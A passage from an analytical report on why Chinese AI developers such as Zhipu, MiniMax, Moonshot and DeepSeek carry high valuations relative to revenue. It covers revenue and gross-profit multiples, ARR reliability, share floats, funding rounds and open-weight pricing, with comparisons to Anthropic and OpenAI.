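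Using revenue for the year to June 2026 instead of 2025 revenue roughly halves the multiples. Zhipu's revenue in the first half of 2026 was 954 million yuan, five times as much as a year earlier, which implies about 190 million for the first half of 2025. Adding the newer half-year to the 2025 total and subtracting the older one gives about 1.49 billion yuan, or $222 million, for the year to June 2026. Zhipu's valuation is about 330 times that revenue. By the same method, MiniMax's multiple falls from 197 on its 2025 revenue to 95 on its revenue for the year to June.

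These numbers are far higher than the ARR multiples because so much of the growth came after June. Zhipu's August ARR of $1.6 billion equals $133 million a month. Its API and open platform brought in about $123 million in the first half, or 86.5% of the company's revenue for that period. August alone therefore brought in more than the platform did in the six months to June, as Huxiu also reported. The accounts to June include none of that growth, while using ARR means assuming that all of it will last.

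Trailing revenue also lags when a company is growing this fast. At the share price peak on May 29, Zhipu was worth more than 1,000 times its 2025 revenue, by Lee's calculation. That multiple has since fallen by about a third, entirely because Zhipu's market capitalization fell. Its multiple of ARR fell much further, from between about 110 and 450 at the May peak to 46 by August. The May range is based on Huxiu's figures for the ARR of Zhipu's API business, which was about $250 million in March and nearly $1 billion in July.

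The American multiples also rise when calculated from 2025 revenue. You and Bye put Anthropic's annualized revenue at $1 billion at the start of 2025 and $9 billion at the end. The $9 billion was the pace reached by December, so the company must have booked much less over the year. If revenue grew at a constant percentage rate, the year's total was about $3.6 billion (the $8 billion increase divided by ln 9, the natural logarithm of the growth factor). Anthropic's valuation of $965 billion is roughly 265 times that.

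For OpenAI, the same source implies growth from about $5.5 billion to $21 billion, which gives revenue of about $11.6 billion and a multiple of roughly 73. You and Bye caution that the dates and amounts behind such figures are uncertain, so these two results are approximate.

On 2025 revenue, Zhipu's multiple is still more than twice Anthropic's, while MiniMax's is somewhat lower than Anthropic's. MiniMax's and Anthropic's multiples stay fairly close on both measures because the two companies grew at similar rates in 2026. MiniMax's ARR rose about eightfold between December and August, and Anthropic's about sevenfold between the start of the year and the end of July.

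### The price of a dollar of gross profit

Dividing a company's ARR multiple by its gross margin gives the price of one dollar of its annual gross profit. According to iFeng, Rhodium estimates company-wide gross margins of about 65% for Anthropic, 45% for DeepSeek in July, and, in the first half of 2026, 26% for Zhipu and 18% for MiniMax. A dollar of annual gross profit is therefore priced at about $32 for Anthropic (21 ÷ 0.65), $362 for DeepSeek (163 ÷ 0.45), $177 for Zhipu (46 ÷ 0.26) and $111 for MiniMax (20 ÷ 0.18).

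The gap with Anthropic widens for all three companies when their valuations are divided by gross profit instead of revenue. MiniMax's multiple looked about equal to Anthropic's on revenue, but is about three and a half times as high on gross profit.

MiniMax's margin might improve as it grows, but its accounts show only slow progress. Between the first halves of 2025 and 2026, its revenue rose by $86.1 million and its gross profit by $17.1 million. It kept about 20 cents of each extra dollar after the cost of serving customers, barely more than its 18-cent average. If that rate also applied to its August sales, the company would still be valued at close to $100 per dollar of gross profit.

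DeepSeek's result is much less certain, because its margin dates from July and it raised prices in August. If its ARR in July was $500 million and serving customers cost 55% of that, or $275 million a year, its annual gross profit was $225 million. If the price rise then doubled revenue while use and costs stayed the same, gross profit would rise to $725 million. The $74 billion valuation would then be about 100 times gross profit, a lower multiple than Zhipu's or MiniMax's. If the extra revenue came from extra use instead and the margin stayed at 45%, the multiple would be 164. Both multiples are far below 362, but even the lower one is three times Anthropic's.

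Some sources give margins for the API business alone, which can differ greatly from the company-wide figure. Huxiu's October article puts DeepSeek's API margin at about 83%. Its company-wide margin is lower, at 45%, most likely because of the cost of running its chatbot, which has about 130 million monthly users. Zhipu's API margin was 24.6% in the first half of 2026, according to Zhang. Dividing the original ARR multiples by these API margins gives nearly equal results, 196 for DeepSeek and 187 for Zhipu.

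The company-wide margin is better for judging a valuation, because DeepSeek's shareholders also bear the cost of the chatbot. The API margin is a better indication of what one additional API sale would earn. Comparing one company's API margin with another's company-wide margin is misleading. Huxiu's September article compares DeepSeek's API margin of 82.9% with an expected figure of over 60% for Anthropic, and concludes that DeepSeek's is higher. But the Anthropic figure is close to that company's company-wide margin. Huxiu's later article puts Anthropic's API margin above 80%, about the same as DeepSeek's.

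### How far ARR can be trusted

Zhipu's ARR of $2 billion is plausible even though it annualizes a single week of sales. ARR based on monthly sales grew by a factor of about 1.6 between July and August, to $1.6 billion. A month's average roughly matches the pace in the middle of that month, so another half-month of the same growth would multiply August's figure by the square root of 1.6, or about 1.26, and bring ARR to about $2 billion by the end of August. Zhipu therefore didn't need an unusually good week to reach that figure. Epoch AI's figure for September is lower, at $1.8 billion, so either the growth had stopped or the estimate used older sales.

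A temporary promotion can inflate sales in the period that a company annualizes. On August 26, Zhipu put its GLM 5.3 Flash model on the OpenRouter marketplace at half price and released the weights, which allowed other companies to sell access to it. Within 20 days, Zhipu's share of the model's tokens on OpenRouter fell from 88% to 22% and its daily volume fell by 70%, although total use of the model rose by 17%, according to Zhang. Anyone who annualized Zhipu's sales of the model from the first days of the offer would have projected a full year of volume that had mostly disappeared three weeks later. OpenRouter is only one sales channel, so the example doesn't show how much Zhipu's total revenue changed.

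**Revenue that may not recur.** Customers who pay by the token don't commit to buying again. 卜 reports in *MiniMax上半年收入同比暴增283%，开放平台成第一大收入来源，经调整净亏损扩大111.2%* that MiniMax booked $82.5 million of its first-half 2026 revenue at a point in time and $34.1 million over a period. Companies usually spread a subscription over the months it covers, so the split is a rough guide to how much revenue comes from continuing contracts. The share booked at a point in time rose from 60% in the first half of 2025 to 71% a year later.

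If only the other 29% of MiniMax's $800 million counted as recurring, its ARR would be about $234 million and its multiple would be 67. This test is too harsh, since many customers who pay by use do come back, but it shows how much the low multiple depends on those customers returning.

The two American companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, record sales through cloud platforms differently. If a customer pays $100 through a platform that keeps $30, Anthropic records $100 of revenue and OpenAI would record $70, although each ends up with $70. Anthropic's multiple of ARR is therefore too low relative to OpenAI's. Dividing the multiples by gross margin corrects this only if Anthropic counts the platform's cut as a cost of serving customers.

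The effect is too small to explain the high Chinese multiples. If every sale of Claude went through a cloud platform that kept half the money, Anthropic's ARR would halve and its original multiple would double to 42. That is still below Zhipu's 46 and Moonshot's 50, though more than twice MiniMax's 20.

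## How did the valuations rise so far ahead of revenue?

Much of the gap already existed when Zhipu and MiniMax listed in January 2026, each at a valuation of about $6.5 billion and with revenue of roughly $100 million a year. Their valuations then grew faster than revenue until early summer, when revenue began to catch up. By August, Zhipu, MiniMax and Moonshot were all valued at lower multiples of ARR than at the beginning of the year.

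| Multiple of ARR | Early 2026 | Late May to July | August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhipu | 88 (listing price) | 110 to 450 (May 29 peak) | 46 |
| MiniMax | 65 (listing price) | 77 to 110 (May 29) | 15 to 20 |
| Moonshot | 80 (February round) | 117 (July round) | 50 |

Zhipu's ratio of 88 is based on the January ARR of $74 million that iFeng took from Rhodium's report. The whole company booked $107 million in 2025, so that ARR probably covers only the API business, which would make the ratio somewhat too high. DeepSeek is missing because the press accounts give no ARR for it before the summer.

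### Zhipu and MiniMax on the stock market

Zhipu sold 37.4 million new shares at HK$116.20 each and raised over HK$4.3 billion ($560 million), according to Baker McKenzie (2026), the law firm that advised the underwriters. The shares slipped just below the offer price on the first morning of trading, January 8 (TMTPost, *Zhipu AI Shares Fall Below IPO Price in Hong Kong Debut*, 2026). They closed that day at HK$131.50, which valued the company at about HK$57.9 billion ($7.4 billion), according to Wang's *AI large-model company Zhipu gains more than 13% in HK debut* (2026).

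MiniMax had a much stronger debut a day later. RTHK's *MiniMax share price doubles on Hong Kong debut* (2026) reports that it sold shares at HK$165, raised HK$4.8 billion and closed at HK$345. AFP's *Chinese AI unicorn MiniMax soars 109 percent in Hong Kong debut* (2026) puts the sum at $619 million. The buyers knew that MiniMax's revenue for the first nine months of 2025 was $53.4 million (Caixin Global, 2026), or about $71 million a year at that pace. The first day's closing price valued the company at roughly 190 times that annual figure.

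Over the next five months Zhipu overtook MiniMax. Lee reports that on May 29 Zhipu's shares reached an intraday high of HK$1,993, more than 17 times their offer price, for a market capitalization above HK$880 billion. MiniMax closed that day at HK$840, about five times its offer price. By June 12, Zhipu's shares had fallen 45% to HK$1,097 and MiniMax's had fallen 53% to HK$396, though Lee measures Zhipu's fall from the intraday high and MiniMax's from the close.

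Zhipu's shares then nearly tripled in ten days. On the morning of June 22 they rose as much as 42% to HK$2,980 (Feng, 2026, *Zhipu AI market cap tops HK$1 trillion after GLM-5.2 release*). At that price the company was worth HK$1.33 trillion, or about $170 billion (钛媒体, *万亿智谱，建立在2.67%流通盘上的资本幻觉*, TMTPost's Chinese site). In July Zhipu set out to use the high price to raise HK$31.4 billion by selling new shares, about seven times what its listing had brought in (Cao, 2026, *Shares soar as Zhipu AI and Iluvatar CoreX launch secondary placements*).

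By August, Zhipu's valuation had fallen by more than half from its June peak but was still about eleven times its valuation at listing. MiniMax's shares, by contrast, traded at HK$314 in late August, below their closing price on their first day in January, although the company's ARR had grown about eightfold since December.

### Moonshot's rounds

Moonshot is private, so its valuation moved in steps. It was worth about $4 billion at the end of 2025. *Moonshot AI Achieves $4.8 Billion Valuation Amid Growing Investor Interest* (Miller, 2026) describes a step to nearly $4.8 billion in January, which fuller accounts of the company's fundraising leave out. The table lists each later round with the latest ARR reported by then.

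| Round (2026) | Valuation | Money raised | Latest ARR | Multiple of ARR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January or February | $8 to $10 billion | $0.7 billion | $100 million (February) | 80 to 100 |
| May | $20 billion | about $2 billion | $200 million (April) | 100 |
| July | $35 billion | $3.5 billion | $300 million (June) | 117 |
| August, still open | $50 billion before new money | not disclosed | $300 million (June) | 167 |

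Reports of Moonshot's fundraising differ. Caixin Global reported that it completed a round at an $8 billion valuation in late February, while Forkast reported that it raised $700 million at a $10 billion valuation in January. These may be different rounds. Wang Jie, an investor in Moonshot, told Caixin Global that many Chinese companies were running three rounds at once, with valuations that could differ threefold.

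In May, Moonshot sought $2 billion at a valuation of $18 billion before the new money, or $20 billion after it. It next sought a valuation of up to $30 billion, according to OODA Loop's *Moonshot AI eyes US$30 billion valuation as China’s AI race intensifies*. Dina (2026), in *Moonshot AI seeks $30bn valuation, 7x jump in six months*, called this the third round in half a year. Moonshot had hoped to raise $1 billion to $2 billion but raised $3.5 billion at a valuation of $35 billion, according to Bloomberg's *China’s Moonshot AI passes funding goal to hit $45.2 billion valuation* (2026), whose headline uses Singapore dollars. The $35 billion includes the new money, because Dina (2026), in *Moonshot chases $50bn valuation with a double raise*, had put the same round at $31.5 billion a week earlier, which is $3.5 billion less.

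The last step, to $50 billion, is the least certain. TechNode's *Moonshot AI reportedly opens pre-IPO round at $50 billion valuation* (2026) relied on one person familiar with the deal, who said that institutions were registering the amounts they intended to invest. Moonshot hadn't confirmed the round, which was still open at the beginning of September. So the $50 billion in Rhodium's comparison was an asking price, much like DeepSeek's $74 billion, although Moonshot apparently had interested investors.

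Up to July, Moonshot's valuation and revenue grew at similar rates. The valuation roughly quadrupled from the February round, while ARR tripled. The valuation was already about 80 times ARR when ARR first reached $100 million, and later investors paid a similar or somewhat higher multiple.

### DeepSeek's first outside money

DeepSeek had no valuation of this kind until the spring, when it began sounding out investors at about 300 billion yuan ($44 billion). In June it raised $7.4 billion at a valuation above $50 billion, according to *Moonshot, DeepSeek, and the Great Chinese AI IPO Rush* (Gordon, 2026). The two figures are consistent if the first excludes the $7.4 billion.

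The terms were unusual. Tencent, the online retailer JD.com and the battery maker CATL accepted non-voting shares and agreed not to sell them for five years. The National Artificial Intelligence Industry Investment Fund, a state fund, received voting shares without that restriction. The largest buyer was Liang Wenfeng himself, who invested 20 billion yuan, or almost $3 billion.

Liang's purchase is weak evidence of what DeepSeek is worth. When a founder who owns more than 80% of a company buys new shares in it, the money goes to a business the founder mostly owns, so the founder loses little if the price is too high. Outside investors paid the remaining $4.5 billion or so for about 9% of the company. But the commercial investors among them got non-voting shares that they can't sell until 2031, and investors would ordinarily want a discount for those restrictions.

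Two explanations have circulated for why Liang took outside money. Gordon cites reports that rivals were poaching DeepSeek's researchers with share options. Once investors have valued DeepSeek, its researchers can more easily compare its own options with a rival's offer. Dina, citing The Information, reports that Anthropic's April preview of its Mythos model persuaded Liang that keeping up would take far more data and computing power. Both explanations could be true, but neither does much to explain why investors valued the company at $50 billion rather than $20 billion.

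### Few companies to buy, and few shares

Xiong Wei, who covers Chinese internet companies for the Swiss bank UBS, attributes part of the high valuations to scarcity. Investors who wanted shares in a developer of large models had very few to choose from because OpenAI and Anthropic were still private, so their money went into Zhipu and MiniMax. Xiong also points to the two companies' short trading histories and the small number of their shares on the market.

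Zhipu's free float was tiny because eleven cornerstone investors took 25.68 million of the 37.42 million shares it sold in January, leaving only 11.74 million to trade. Cornerstone investors commit to buying before a listing and agree not to sell for a set period afterwards.

Suppose a fund wants to buy a million Zhipu shares when the price is HK$1,100. That is about 0.2% of the company but 8.5% of the free float, so the fund has to bid higher to find enough sellers. If the price reaches HK$1,200 by the last purchase, the fund will have spent about HK$1.15 billion. Because market capitalization applies the latest price to all 440 million shares, it will have risen by HK$44 billion, or about HK$38 for every HK$1 the fund spent.

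Zhipu's jump on June 22 followed this pattern. Its shares rose 42% in a morning, from about HK$2,100 to HK$2,980, adding roughly HK$390 billion ($50 billion) to its market capitalization. 钛媒体 reports that about HK$9.3 billion of Zhipu shares traded that day. The whole free float was worth only HK$35 billion at the peak.

The same article says that more than 600% of the free float changed hands that day, but this figure divides the value of that day's trading, at June prices, by the float's value at the January offer price. With both valued at June prices, about a third of the float changed hands, which is still very high for one day. The article also cites unnamed market watchers who suspected that a single large player controlled the price. It offers no trading records to support this, and a float this small could produce such swings without manipulation.

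A small float makes a price move further in either direction, and the fall in early June was as steep as the rise had been. It can't explain why buyers outnumbered sellers to begin with. The extreme prices of late May and late June probably depended on the small float, but the valuation didn't collapse once there were more shares to trade. The free float tripled in July, when the cornerstone investors' lock-up ended, and Zhipu was worth about $74 billion in August, compared with about $62 billion on June 12.

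Scarcity alone doesn't explain the rise. It applied equally to Zhipu and MiniMax, but between January and late May Zhipu's value rose seventeenfold and MiniMax's fivefold. Wang Jie attributed the difference to Zhipu's focus on coding, where revenue was growing fastest, and to a loss of confidence in MiniMax after Anthropic accused it of distillation, or training on the outputs of Anthropic's models without permission. So investors were distinguishing between the few companies available, even if they were paying too much for both.

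Investors who put $3.5 billion into Moonshot in July also got only a tenth of the company. But investors in a private round usually negotiate for weeks and can see the company's books, so one impatient buyer can't change the price within hours.

### American valuations as a yardstick

Chinese investors use the American companies as their reference point, according to Caixin Global. OpenAI was valued at $852 billion in March, and by May Anthropic's valuation had reached $900 billion before new investment, up from $183 billion in an earlier round. A Chinese developer valued at $20 billion or even $50 billion looked small by comparison.

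Investors can't have been copying the American multiples. Anthropic's valuation in May was about 20 times its ARR. Zhipu's API business had an ARR of about $250 million in March, so the same multiple would value it at about $5 billion. That is less than Zhipu was worth when it listed, and far less than its $112 billion valuation at the end of May.

The comparison makes more sense if buyers are betting on how much the winners will be worth. If each winner is worth $900 billion, and a buyer thinks Zhipu has a one-in-eight chance of becoming one, then about $112 billion is a fair price even if the company is worthless otherwise. (This ignores the years of waiting and the new shares Zhipu would have to issue along the way.) On this reasoning, when Anthropic's valuation rises fivefold, Zhipu's should too at the same odds, even if Zhipu hasn't sold anything more. It's less clear that one in eight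 was reasonable. 钛媒体 notes that the investment bank Jefferies had a target price of HK$912.55 for Zhipu's shares, less than a third of the June 22 high.

Wang Lixing, chief executive of the investment bank China Renaissance, told Caixin Global that investors were using the market prices of listed companies like Zhipu to value those that were still private. In early June, when Zhipu was worth about $80 billion, DeepSeek was seeking a valuation of $59 billion and Moonshot $30 billion, according to Dina. Moonshot's ARR that month was $300 million, but the company may well have looked cheap next to Zhipu.

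But private valuations followed the market up much more readily than down. Zhipu's shares were falling sharply when Moonshot was seeking a $30 billion valuation, and Moonshot got slightly more. Between late June and August, Zhipu lost over half its value while the valuation Moonshot sought rose to $50 billion. One reason is that a private company chooses when to sell shares. It tends to open a round after good news and wait when the news is bad, so its past valuations leave out the weeks when investors would have paid less.

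### New models

The good news was usually a new model release. Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July. Bloomberg reports that it came close to the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI and that its debut set off a sell-off in technology stocks. One person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that Moonshot's daily sales then rose at least sixfold. Investors could see both the model and the sales, and TechNode's source said their interest grew stronger after the launch.

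K3 can explain only part of the rise in Moonshot's valuation. Moonshot was already seeking $30 billion in early June, more than a month before K3's release, so the sevenfold rise to that point had other causes. K3 probably accounts for the extra money in the July round and for the later rise from $35 billion to $50 billion. It also raised revenue more than the valuation. ARR roughly tripled to $1 billion while the asking price rose 43%, so Moonshot's multiple fell to 50.

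Zhipu's rebound in June also followed a release, but a US restriction on a competitor came at about the same time. On June 12, according to 钛媒体, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users' access to its Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Zhipu announced GLM-5.2 the next day and released it on June 17. By June 22 it ranked second on Code Arena, a public ranking of coding models, behind only Fable 5. Dina (2026), in *Zhipu share sale*, credits both the gap Anthropic left and the earlier rally with giving Zhipu a rare chance to raise money. No one can separate the model's effect from the ban's, because the model would have been worth less to customers who could still buy a better one.

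Zhipu joined the Hang Seng Tech index on June 8. Funds that track the index had to buy the shares at any price, and the company became available to mainland investors through the trading link with Hong Kong. 第一财经's *智谱市值跌破6000亿港元* (2026) reported a market capitalization below HK$600 billion on June 5. A week later it was below HK$500 billion, so the forced buying didn't stop the fall, though it may have added to the rebound.

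### State-backed buyers

Much more money was available in 2026. The leading start-ups raised about 9 billion yuan from private investors in all of 2025, according to iFeng, and 179 billion yuan from private rounds and listings in the first eight months of 2026. State funds and related institutions supplied about a quarter of this year's direct investment in Chinese AI. Forkast reports that state-backed capital anchored Moonshot's January round, and China Money Network's *Moonshot AI Firm Files for Hong Kong IPO, Eyes $3 Billion Raise* (2026) names the state-owned telephone company China Mobile among the investors in May.

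State money partly replaced foreign money. ChinaTalk's *Why China’s AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy* reports that deals involving foreign investors fell from 54.8% of Chinese venture investment by value in 2018 to roughly 20% in 2023. The United States has barred its investors from backing Chinese AI companies since January 2025, and by May 2026 Beijing also required American investments to get its approval, according to Lazarus (2026). Without the state funds, the start-ups would have had fewer buyers for their shares, and perhaps lower valuations.

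It is harder to show that state funds pushed prices above what other investors would pay. The DeepSeek round gives no sign that the state fund cared less about price than other investors did, although a fund with a political goal might. If everyone paid the same price per share, the state fund got a better deal than Tencent, JD.com and CATL, because it received votes and the right to sell, and they received neither. The steepest rise, Zhipu's, happened on the Hong Kong stock exchange, where anyone could buy shares.

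## Why do widely used Chinese models bring in so little revenue?

Chinese developers earn little relative to how much their models are used, mainly because the models are cheap and most are open-weight. Other companies can run copies of open-weight models, sell access to them and keep the money.

Figures from Vercel, whose gateway passes programmers' requests to models from many suppliers, show how low prices limit revenue. In June 2026, Chinese open-weight models handled 29% of the gateway's tokens but accounted for less than 4% of spending, according to MarketScale. A token from one of them therefore cost about a tenth as much as a token from the other models. DeepSeek handled most of the Chinese models' tokens, with 22.6% of the gateway's total, less than two percentage points behind Google (Vercel, 2026).

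Gateway data probably overstate how widely businesses use Chinese models, because gateways attract programmers who are ready to switch models. Nolan (2026) reports in *Chinese open-source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* that 6.1% of the corporate-card company Ramp's business customers that spent money on AI in July paid for a platform serving open-weight models, up from 4.5% in January. Anthropic's share was 43.5%.

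### Where a dollar goes

LeadLeo Research Institute's *Where China's AI models really make money* explains that customers can get a closed model only through a seller the developer has authorized. With an open-weight model, they have more choices, some of which earn the developer nothing. The table uses OpenRouter's fee of about 5%, as given in Sacra's *Chinese models drive OpenRouter growth*, and the 30% share that Moonshot has requested from American cloud companies.

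| What the customer does | What the developer gets from each dollar |
|---|---|
| Buys from the developer's own API | $1, minus the cost of running the model |
| Buys from the developer through OpenRouter | about 95 cents, minus the cost of running the model |
| Buys from another host through OpenRouter | usually nothing |
| Buys from a cloud company that shares revenue | up to 30 cents, with no running costs |
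| Runs the model on its own machines | nothing |

Cloud companies in China also sell access to other developers' models. Alibaba Cloud's Bailian platform offers GLM, MiniMax and DeepSeek models alongside its own Qwen and charges by the token. Alibaba can afford to give Qwen away because it earns money from computing and storage whenever a model runs on its cloud, but Zhipu and MiniMax have no such cloud business. Alibaba's AI cloud and computing services earned $7.1 billion in the second quarter of 2026, according to Zhang, and its chief executive, Wu Yongming, says open models have raised demand.

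### The case of GLM 5.3 Flash

The fullest example is in *How do Chinese AI companies make money?*, an October 2026 report by Cheryl Wu and Anson Ho listed in Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. It describes a Zhipu model that first appeared anonymously as Ox Alpha and was praised by programmers. Zhipu then renamed it GLM 5.3 Flash and announced a price of $0.15 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens.

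Zhipu launched the model at half price on August 26 and published the weights the same day. Other companies began selling access within hours. Twelve rival hosts offered the model a day later, and by September 15 there were 26 hosts, eight of which charged less than Zhipu.

In those 20 days Zhipu's share of the model's tokens on OpenRouter fell from 88% to 22%, while total use rose by 17%. By mid-September Zhipu was supplying about 70% fewer tokens than at the start, while its rivals were supplying more than seven times as many.

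Price was probably the main cause. Wu and Ho found that a developer's share of tokens falls sharply when it charges more than the cheapest host. The end of the half-price offer may also have contributed, if it came within the 20 days. But some customers wouldn't have bought from Zhipu at any price. Sinolytics' *China's cheap AI flood* reports that Airbnb, for example, says it uses Chinese open-weight models only through certified US-based providers.

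Zhipu may have lost little profit on those sales. Its API business as a whole spends about 75 cents of each dollar of revenue on serving customers. If GLM 5.3 Flash cost the same share of its normal price to run, each half-price sale lost money.

### How much of the spending reaches DeepSeek?

Wu and Ho also estimate that DeepSeek receives only about 8% of what customers spend on its models. Zhang presents this as a share of all spending. A South China Morning Post report, which Sputnik's sister site InoSMI translated into Russian, describes it more narrowly, as a share of what buyers spend on DeepSeek's models through OpenRouter, which would include payments to other hosts of those models.

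The narrower reading is more plausible. If DeepSeek's ARR of about $1 billion were only 8% of all spending on its models, customers would be spending about $12.5 billion a year on them. That is more than the combined ARR of the seven developers in Rhodium's comparison. Customers who buy directly from DeepSeek don't appear in OpenRouter's figures, and DeepSeek receives everything they pay.

The share may also have been higher before August, when DeepSeek raised its prices and gave other hosts more room to undercut it.

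### What a task costs

According to Huxiu, Rhodium puts the price of a standard task at $0.04 to $0.50 for most leading Chinese models and $2 to $4 for the top Claude tier. The Claude tier therefore costs 4 to 100 times as much, depending on the models compared. A model with cheap tokens loses some of its price advantage if it needs more of them to complete a task.

Prices also vary widely among Chinese models. In July, a million output tokens cost $15 with Kimi K3, $4.40 with GLM-5.2 and $0.87 with DeepSeek's V4 Pro, compared with $50 for Claude Fable 5, according to Fortune.

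Most of Anthropic's customers buy cheaper models than Fable 5, the top Claude tier. In Ramp's data, Fable 5 made up only 6% of the tokens that businesses bought from Anthropic and 11.4% of their spending on its models. But even the cheaper Claude Opus 4.8 costs $25 per million output tokens, about 89 times as much as DeepSeek's V4 Flash.

Low-priced models can still earn high margins. The clearest example is DeepSeek's API, which had a gross margin of about 83% in July. Epoch AI itself estimates a margin of 70% to 80% for the V4 models and 85% for Opus 4.8 sold through Anthropic's API. Zhang attributes DeepSeek's margin to efficient software for running the models and to the company's use of more than 70% of its computing power for training. Gross margin excludes training costs, so DeepSeek's figure partly depends on how it divides the cost of any chips used for both training and running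 models.

DeepSeek earns far less per token than Anthropic, even with similar margins. V4 Pro's July price left about 72 cents of gross profit per million output tokens at an 83% margin, while Opus 4.8 leaves about $21 at an 85% margin. DeepSeek would have to sell roughly 30 times as many tokens to make the same gross profit.

### Margins by line of business

The other developers' margins vary widely by product.

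| Developer | Line of business | Period | Gross margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | Consumer apps | January to September 2025 | 4.7% |
| MiniMax | API platform and business services | January to September 2025 | 69.4% |
| Zhipu | Custom installations | 2025 | 48.8% |
| Zhipu | API | 2025 | 18.9% |
| Zhipu | API | January to June 2026 | 24.6% |

**Consumer apps.** MiniMax's apps averaged 27.6 million monthly users in the first nine months of 2025, but only 1.77 million of them, or about 6%, paid. The share was similar for ChatGPT, where about 5% of roughly 900 million weekly users paid in 2025. OpenAI spent $3.9 billion a year running its models for the rest.

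Chinese models bring in less revenue because their paying users spend less. ChatGPT Plus starts at $20 a month, while the standard plan for MiniMax's video generator Hailuo costs as little as 55 yuan ($8). A January 2026 article in The Economist, *Chinese AI models are popular. But can they make money?*, put ChatGPT's App Store revenue at $1.7 billion and that of ten Chinese chatbots at $500,000. These figures exclude payments on Android phones, but that could hardly explain a gap of more than 3,000-fold.

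MiniMax also sells advertising in its companion app Talkie, which brought in 20.9% of the company's revenue in those nine months. But the apps contributed little profit. If they made up about 70% of MiniMax's $53.4 million revenue for the nine months, the same share as in the first half of that year, they left about $1.8 million after the cost of serving users. The much smaller business side left about $11 million.

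DeepSeek also has to cover the cost of its free chatbot. The company made about $32 million of gross profit on revenue of $70.7 million in the first seven months of 2026. The same revenue would have produced about $59 million of gross profit at the API's margin. Everything outside the API, including the chatbot, therefore cost DeepSeek up to $27 million more than it brought in.

**API sales.** MiniMax's sales to businesses have also become less profitable. Businesses and developers supplied 63.4% of its revenue in the first half of 2026, but its overall margin was only 17.9%. If the consumer apps still had a margin of 4.7%, the margin on business sales fell from 69.4% to about 26%. It could have stayed at 69.4% only if the apps lost about 71 cents on every dollar of revenue, which is hard to believe. The 26% is close to Zhipu's API margin, so DeepSeek's 83% looks like an exception among the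 Chinese start-ups.

Banks, government agencies and state-owned companies often want a custom installation on their own machines to keep their data in-house. Zhipu, for instance, worked with a state-owned group in Hangzhou on models for public transport, flood control, and road and bridge maintenance.

Zhipu has been withdrawing from installation work, although its margin was more than twice that of the API. Installations fell from 73.7% of revenue in 2025 to 13.5% in the first half of 2026. Revenue from them fell from about 534 million yuan in the full year to 129 million in the half year, a decline even after allowing for the shorter period. Zhipu says in its interim report that delivery and maintenance costs are hard to reduce, which limits the benefit of growing larger. Serving another API customer mostly takes more computing power, but each new installation, such as a flood-control system,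 needs its own engineers.

Zhipu's shift from installations to its API has lowered its margin but not its gross profit. Installations earned about 260 million yuan in gross profit in 2025, and the API earned about 36 million. In the first half of 2026 alone, the API earned about 203 million.

### Charging the hosts

Moonshot is trying to collect money from the companies that host its models. It published Kimi K3's weights on July 27. According to Willison (2026), the license requires a business that sells access to models to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially if the business and its affiliates have had more than $20 million in total revenue over any 12 consecutive months. Zhang calls this a modified MIT license, after a standard license that lets people do almost anything with software, but Willison points out that Moonshot no longer uses that name.

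The $20 million threshold applies to all of a company's revenue, including sales unrelated to K3. Interconnected calls it "comically low" and argues that practically every host will have to make a deal with Moonshot.

K3 also attracted fewer hosts at first than GLM 5.3 Flash did. OpenRouter listed seven providers when Moonshot released the weights, and most charged the same $3 per million input tokens. The model's files take up 1.56 terabytes, so smaller hosts may lack the hardware to run it. The license may also have discouraged some hosts.

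Zhang gives several reasons to doubt that Moonshot can enforce the terms. Copyright may not protect a model's weights, because American law generally requires a human author and an automated training process produces the weights. Moonshot would also struggle to trace who is selling K3 and how much they earn from it. Companies that use K3 only internally don't need an agreement.

The condition may not cover companies that build products on K3 either. Harvey, which makes software for lawyers, based its own model, Harvey Tenet, on K3. Its customers are buying legal software rather than access to K3.

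Moonshot has asked large cloud companies for up to 30% of their K3 revenue, and these companies are easier to find. One of them, Amazon, began offering K3 in September and added Zhipu's GLM-5.3 in October. Zhipu receives a share of the revenue, but the size of that share is not public.

Zhipu keeps about 25 cents of each dollar it earns through its own API after paying for computing. If a cloud company did the computing and gave Zhipu a 30% share of sales, Zhipu would make slightly more gross profit on less than a third of the revenue. DeepSeek keeps about 83 cents, so the same deal would be attractive only if it brought in customers who would otherwise have paid DeepSeek nothing.

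Moonshot has kept publishing its models' weights while it looks for ways to charge users. It released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November, according to People's Daily Online's *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026).

### Will the users pay later?

Supporters of open weights argue that reaching more users is worth some lost sales. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution points out in Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* that Moonshot can keep selling API access and subscriptions while others host K3. Moonshot also gains influence among users it lacks the hardware to serve. An August commentary in Fortune (2026) adds that overseas cloud companies bear much of the cost of running the models.

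The argument about cost is convincing, especially for developers that are short of chips. It is less certain that free users will become paying ones. BOFIT, the Bank of Finland's institute for emerging economies, describes the strategy as relying largely on future revenue. The GLM 5.3 Flash case offers little support for the strategy so far, since Zhipu's own sales volume fell while total use rose. But three weeks is a short test, and the open weights may have helped attract the first users.

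A customer who has downloaded a model can keep using it without paying the developer, so the developer needs a better model to sell. The developer also has to persuade the customer to buy access directly, even though another host may offer the same model for less.

An investor quoted in Yicai Global's *Chinese AI Models Gain Ground Overseas as Open Source Challenges US Rivals* (2026) expects open models to draw future revenue away from American developers. Chinese developers could still gain little of that revenue. Thomson Reuters has moved some document-review work from Claude to its own model, which it built on Alibaba's Qwen. Anthropic loses those sales, but Alibaba earns nothing from the download itself.

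## Could growth justify the valuations?

If Zhipu and Moonshot keep growing at anything like their pace in the summer of 2026, their multiples of ARR could fall to Anthropic's within months. Their shares would still be expensive, because the two companies probably make less profit per dollar of sales than Anthropic does.

### How fast has revenue grown?

Zhipu's ARR rose from $74 million in January to $1.6 billion in August, or about 55% a month. Zhipu took five months to get from $100 million to $1 billion, while Anthropic took 15, according to 华尔街见闻's *报道：智谱ARR达到10亿美元，半年增长15倍* (2026). The comparison slightly favors Zhipu, because by 2026 many programmers were already used to paying for AI.

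| Developer | ARR at start | ARR at end | Average growth per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhipu | $74 million (January 2026) | $1.6 billion (August) | 55% |
| Moonshot | $100 million (February 2026) | $1.0 billion (August, assumed) | 47% |
| Anthropic | $9 billion (end of 2025) | $65 billion (July) | 33% |
| MiniMax | $100 million (December 2025) | $800 million (August) | 30% |
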